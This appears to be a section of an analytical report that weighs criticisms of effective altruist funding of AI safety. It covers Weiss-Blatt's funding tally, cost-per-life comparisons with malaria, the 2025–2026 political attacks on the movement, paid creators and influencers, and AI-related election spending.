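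Financial interest is a further reason for suspicion. Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and critics told Politico that licensing would protect established companies like it. He promised to put any returns into his philanthropy, and Open Philanthropy argued that such rules would burden the largest companies most. Jaan Tallinn led the same investment round and is the main funder of SaferAI, a group that scores AI companies on safety. SaferAI ranks Anthropic first, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, but has also cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. Tallinn's investment is a reason to look harder at how SaferAI arrives at its scores, but it doesn't by itself make them wrong.

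### Malaria and extinction

Pinker's objection is about value, and it would stand even if the grants had bought no influence. He said that half a billion dollars could have saved 100,000 lives from malaria. That works out at $5,000 a life, a common estimate of the cost. The New Atlantis' *Shouldn’t charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?* compared the £15 million cost of a manor house that an effective altruist organisation bought near Oxford with saving 3,458 lives, or about £4,340 each. If the four funders gave only the $431 million in the revised funding guide, Pinker's figure falls to about 86,000 lives.

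The largest funder supports work on malaria as well as AI. The Next Web reported that Coefficient Giving was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to the global health charities that GiveWell recommends. At Pinker's price per life saved, that half would save about 200,000 lives. This doesn't fully answer his objection, because the money that went to AI could also have gone to malaria.

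In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) argues for spending far more. He notes that American policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual output per head. If the danger falls within the next two decades, spreading that amount over the period gives about 5 per cent of output a year. In most scenarios of his fuller model, spending at least 1 per cent of output a year was justified even with no value placed on future generations. For the United States, that is roughly $300 billion a year, or 600 times Weiss-Blatt's total for the whole period.

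Jones values a life at $10 million, which is what a rich country would be willing to pay to save one of its own citizens. Pinker's figure of $5,000 is the cost of saving a life in a poor country. By Jones's standard, malaria prevention is also a bargain, worth 2,000 times its price, so his calculation can't show that AI is the better use of a donor's money.

If extinction would kill the 8 billion people now alive, half a billion dollars spent on AI risk would have to lower the chance of extinction by one in 80,000 to match saving 100,000 lives from malaria. How hard that is to achieve depends on how large the risk was to begin with.

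| Chance of extinction without the spending | Share of that risk the half billion must remove |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 8,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 800 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 80 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 8 |
| 0.001% | More than all of it |

Someone who accepts Jones's 1 per cent figure for the risk can think the grants were worthwhile if they removed even a very small part of it, while someone who thinks extinction from AI is a fantasy will side with Pinker however well the money was spent. Coefficient Giving argues that AI safety is underfunded relative to the scale of the risk, and notes that climate philanthropy is about 20 times larger. This comparison can't persuade sceptics, because they doubt that the risk is so large.

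The other unknown is whether the spending works, and Jones makes his result depend on that too. Researchers can compare malaria deaths in places with and without bed nets. Campos and Schiff point out that donors trying to prevent extinction get almost no such feedback, and that if the catastrophe never comes, they still won't know whether their grants helped prevent it. A grant could even do harm, as the $30 million for OpenAI did if its critics are right that it brought dangerous AI closer. The higher the risk from AI, the greater that harm would be.

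## How the tally has been used and answered in public debate

Five months after publishing the tally, Weiss-Blatt took her history of the AI scare to a policy audience in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024). The primer, written for the Abundance Institute, a think tank that promotes new technologies, adapted parts of her 2023 Techdirt review. A technopanic is an intense public, political and academic reaction to a new technology. Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors accepted that AI can do real harm and that many of its critics are level-headed, but they feared that talk of extinction would push politicians into rules that "chill or cancel beneficial innovation".

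This argument about rhetoric would hold whether or not anyone had paid for the rhetoric. One of its examples is Yudkowsky's proposal that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre, which is alarming regardless of who funded what. Other examples fit the funding story badly because they come from people who are not obvious recipients of effective altruist money. Peggy Noonan, a Wall Street Journal columnist, wanted to pause AI for a few years. Michael Cuenco, an editor at the magazine American Affairs, called for a "Butlerian Jihad", the Dune novels' term for a war on thinking machines.

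The primer used Weiss-Blatt's history to argue against regulation. Eighteen months later, the White House's AI adviser used her research for the same purpose.

### Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In October 2025 that adviser, David Sacks, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, separately suggested that some AI safety advocates were serving themselves or billionaires behind the scenes. Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, reported that safety groups called this an attempt to intimidate critics. The following month Sacks cited Weiss-Blatt's research to support a much bigger accusation.

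According to Roytburg, Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires, and claimed that Open Philanthropy's money had paid for a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. The $1 billion figure attached to his claim came from Weiss-Blatt.

In her original post, Weiss-Blatt said that the field of AI existential risk was not organic. Sacks made the same claim about public opinion, which is far harder to manufacture than a field in a country of more than 300 million people.

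His evidence was a poll in which 83 per cent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. He attributed the difference to "propaganda money". But the two countries differ in much more than their exposure to Open Philanthropy's grants. The Chinese government controls the press and promotes AI, and people there may answer pollsters more cautiously. The question also covers every kind of harm, so an American worried about losing a job counts the same as one worried about extinction.

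A better test would track American opinion over time to see whether it became more negative as the grants grew, or compare the United States with other rich democracies that received little of the money. It would also include asking people what they feared. If a campaign about extinction had caused the distrust, extinction should rank high among their worries. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked extinction lowest, below job losses and damage to human relationships. Seismic was trying to spread the fear of extinction, so it had no obvious reason to understate it. Its finding also supports Adelstein's reply that most people fear different things from the billionaires.

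Open Philanthropy answered a different part of the accusation, the idea that it is against technology. Its spokesperson told Roytburg that technology had drastically improved human well-being and that AI could speed up science and economic growth. The spokesperson also said that AI posed "some unprecedented risks — a view shared by leaders across the political spectrum", and that the organisation supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage them. In the statement, the spokesperson didn't dispute the billion dollars or address how much the money had changed anyone's mind.

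### Paying people to post

In April 2026 *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, a Washington Post story reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reported that AI safety groups were recruiting established online video creators. This was closer to what Sacks had described. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60 per cent of their output during the fellowship dealt with AI's effects on society, including job losses as well as catastrophe.

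ControlAI, a British non-profit, had good reason to pay for an audience, since the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 had drawn just over 8,000 views in total. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored on the popular science channel SciShow drew 1.8 million. FLI had funded 30 projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month.

The story doesn't mention Weiss-Blatt, but it similarly reports that wealthy technology donors spent "hundreds of millions of dollars" over a decade. It adds that they had aimed this money at elite institutions, and that courting the public was a change of strategy. If the donors spent the decade persuading universities, think tanks and officials, most of the billion dollars Sacks complained about did not go on a publicity campaign. At $100,000 a month, FLI's programme would cost $1.2 million a year, or about 0.1 per cent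 of that sum.

The AI industry's supporters seem to have been paying for posts too. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026, identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably taken money to promote articles favourable to the industry, including attacks on "AI doomers". Most of their posts did not disclose any sponsorship, but one named Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Model Republic inferred most of the payments. It is also not a neutral source, since it shares its social media accounts with the Midas Project, a group that scrutinises AI companies.

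### After Jacob Coxon resigned

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation on X and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads one of Anthropic's alignment teams, publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Coxon's post had more than 110 million views when Axios published *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, and 173 million later that month.

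Many people suspected that the panic about AI was orchestrated, but they disagreed about who was behind it. Some took Hubinger's statement for "fear marketing" by Anthropic, weeks before a stock market listing that could value the company at $2 trillion. Welborn (2026), in *Who's Orchestrating The AI-Hysteria Campaign?*, reposted an editorial from Issues & Insights arguing that the panic "can't be organic". The editorial's wording is close to Weiss-Blatt's, but its reasoning is much weaker. Weiss-Blatt at least had grant records, whereas the editorial starts from the premise that a story never becomes popular by accident, which would mean that every popular story is orchestrated.

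President Trump then took up the theme. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic*, reported that he wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. A Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, described these attacks as a way to discredit wider worries about AI before they led to legislation. The attacks did not seem to be working, as 63 per cent of Americans in a Politico poll that month saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

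That doesn't necessarily contradict Seismic's earlier finding, since a person can think extinction is a moderate risk and still worry more about work. But it suggests that the fear had spread quickly, and well beyond the people grants support. Polling by Blue Rose Research suggested that AI's importance to voters had risen more in a week than in the previous year. Grants paid out over years can't easily explain such a sudden jump, though they can explain why organisations were ready to make use of it.

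*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), a Stanford Review investigation, made that case using links between people instead of grant totals. It looked at *Pacing the Frontier*, the July letter in which AI company employees asked the government to slow automated AI development. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter. Encode's financial supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of Weiss-Blatt's four original funders.

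Other links in the article are weak. Wang noted that Guidelight's Page Hedley had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum and had been a director at Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund. But the fund collapsed in 2022, and Hedley was at Longview from 2024 to 2025. The letter also disclosed the help it had received from both non-profits. Even a complete account of who organised it would not explain why some 1,300 employees signed.

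Suspicion of the movement came from the left as well as the right. In Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, published on 6 October, the liberal journalist Josh Marshall found it bizarre that the industry called AI both inevitable and possibly fatal. He pointed to a "REL nexus" of rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists, who were common among both AI developers and those sounding the alarm. He was concerned with their ideas and their presence in both groups, which a funding total doesn't measure.

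Two days later, in Talking Points Memo's *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators*, he explained why this left him stuck. A friend had sent him a RAND report on AI risk, and he liked its proposal for public control of AI. But he found that its footnotes led overwhelmingly to Bostrom, MacAskill, Yudkowsky and others in their circle. He accepted that the risks might be real, though he did not know whom to trust about them. His difficulty is probably the best argument for mapping the field as Weiss-Blatt has done. Open Philanthropy has funded RAND's work on AI. That doesn't show who paid for this report, but a reader who turned to RAND for an independent opinion would want to know it.

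In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replied to the marketing theory rather than to Weiss-Blatt. He argued that company leaders had given the same warnings before they had companies, and that researchers with no ties to the big companies were just as worried. He cited a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half of whom saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. The first argument counts strongly against the idea that the warnings began as sales talk. The survey will not persuade anyone who shares Weiss-Blatt's suspicions, because it comes from AI Impacts, whose funders she criticised in 2023. Neither argument addresses her main claim, which concerns philanthropists.

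### The same test for both sides

Safety advocates also responded by examining their opponents' funding. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 posts on X and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the "woke left". All nine surged just after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz or industry-backed political groups. Johnston conceded that AI safety groups were also well funded and deserved scepticism, but thought the accusation of a paid campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

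Johnston's evidence has much the same weakness as theirs. Critics would have posted more after the biggest AI story of the year whether or not anyone had coordinated them. He also found the accounts by searching for the attacks, so they show that industry insiders joined in but not what share of the critics were insiders. Some of the heaviest posters had no known industry ties, and a few were on the left.

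Election spending is easier to compare because American law requires much of it to be public. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that political action committees focused on AI had spent $72.3 million on the midterm elections by 6 November 2026. Committees favourable to the industry spent $27.9 million, and those that wanted more regulation spent $44.4 million. In October, *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) had reported a similar figure of $48 million from AI safety groups and individual donors.

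So the side that wanted regulation spent about 1.6 times as much as the industry's side, though it did not necessarily raise more. Hashim and Irwin (2026) noted in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Leading the Future, the industry's main committee, had started with more than $100 million. But it took in nothing in the last quarter before the election. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt among OpenAI's staff. The committee still had more than $20 million left after the election.

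Little of the $44.4 million can be described as effective altruist philanthropy. The largest known source on that side was Anthropic, an AI company, which gave $40 million to the non-profit behind one network of committees. The total also includes groups that draw on teachers' unions and Democratic donors. Gage calls these groups populists because they object more to who controls AI than to the technology. Comparing the industry's $27.9 million with Weiss-Blatt's $2.879 billion map would be even more misleading, because the map covers years of research grants and the industry figure covers one election.

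The election results are also weak evidence of what the money achieved. Leading the Future lost all three of the competitive general-election races it entered, but Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, and most of the Republicans whom Anthropic's network backed lost as well. Voters also went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, more likely because of power bills and construction than fear of extinction.

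### Critics who want different things

In *The AI safety debate is confusing*, an NPR guide, McQue (2026) warned against reducing the dispute of autumn 2026 to two camps, one for AI and one against. People who agree that effective altruists have too much money and influence often disagree about everything else.

Sacks and Weiss-Blatt's co-authors want fewer restrictions on AI, while AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates the social effects of algorithms, wants more. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), AlgorithmWatch complained that effective altruism and longtermism receive "outsized resources". Its funding figure, the $336 million from Open Philanthropy, came from the same guide that Weiss-Blatt appears to have used, not from her tally.

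AlgorithmWatch mainly objects to the arithmetic, in which even a 1 per cent chance of harm to an almost unlimited number of future people outweighs any injustice to people now alive. It says that the probabilities are guesses, and that rights shouldn't be left out of the calculation because they are hard to count. It would rather have assessments of how AI systems affect fundamental rights and investigations of discrimination and working conditions. It also thinks that talk of extinction suits AI companies. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argued that these companies flood the debate with possible future dangers, whereas the tobacco companies of the 1950s asked for more research into a known one.

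This is nearly the opposite of Sacks's theory. Sacks thinks existential risk talk exists to bring on regulation, while AlgorithmWatch thinks it helps companies escape accountability. The same grants cannot have both as their main effect. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, is closer to AlgorithmWatch. She compared AI safety funding to governments neglecting drones crashing into airliners and paying bloggers to study superintelligent dogs that might learn to fly them. She wants ordinary, boring regulation by experienced engineers.

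Other critics fear that effective altruists will not restrain AI companies enough. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, published in the magazine AI Frontiers, Williams (2026) wrote that the movement had grown too close to the companies and too open to handing the future over to AI. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) warned that Anthropic's stock market listing would send billions of dollars to the movement. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum has described the danger as a loop in which the movement sends people to work at AI companies, they grow rich and donate, and some of the donations fund the organisations that are supposed to evaluate those companies.

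Some of these critics belong to the ecosystem Weiss-Blatt describes. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, which has depended heavily on Open Philanthropy. He wrote in AI Frontiers that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a universe full of blissful machines. The grants have not produced a single message among recipients.

### Whether to answer at all

Nobody seems to have published a point-by-point rebuttal of Weiss-Blatt's 2023 post. One reason may be that effective altruists accept much of it. Some were also reluctant to answer any hostile coverage, and they argued about this on the Effective Altruism Forum after the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023.

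The member who began the argument thought that ignoring critics had already failed once, with Émile Torres, a former supporter turned critic. The movement had mostly ignored Torres, who went on to gain a large audience and academic allies. The member thought the attacks on Open Philanthropy might become entrenched in the same way. Another member replied that ignoring critics is usually sensible when conflict attracts readers, and doubted that any response would have stopped Torres.

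A third suggestion was to reply in a "calm, boring, and factual" way, to show readers that another side existed rather than to convert the critic. Silence can also look like contempt. This advice suits the tally well because many of the open questions about it are factual, such as which grants it counts twice and how much of the money recipients have received, and a funder could answer them in a page.

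Others thought better replies would not help with people who cared about AI's present harms. Those critics felt ignored, and one member thought they were partly right, because few prominent effective altruists had supported Timnit Gebru, a researcher who had warned about such harms, when Google forced her out. The member proposed an alliance. If 30 per cent of a council cares about present harms and another 30 per cent about extinction, they can together pass a law that neither could pass alone. A sceptic asked what this would mean in practice, arguing that kind words would change little and that, by the movement's own rules, grants for present harms would have to do more good than the same money spent on global health or animal welfare.
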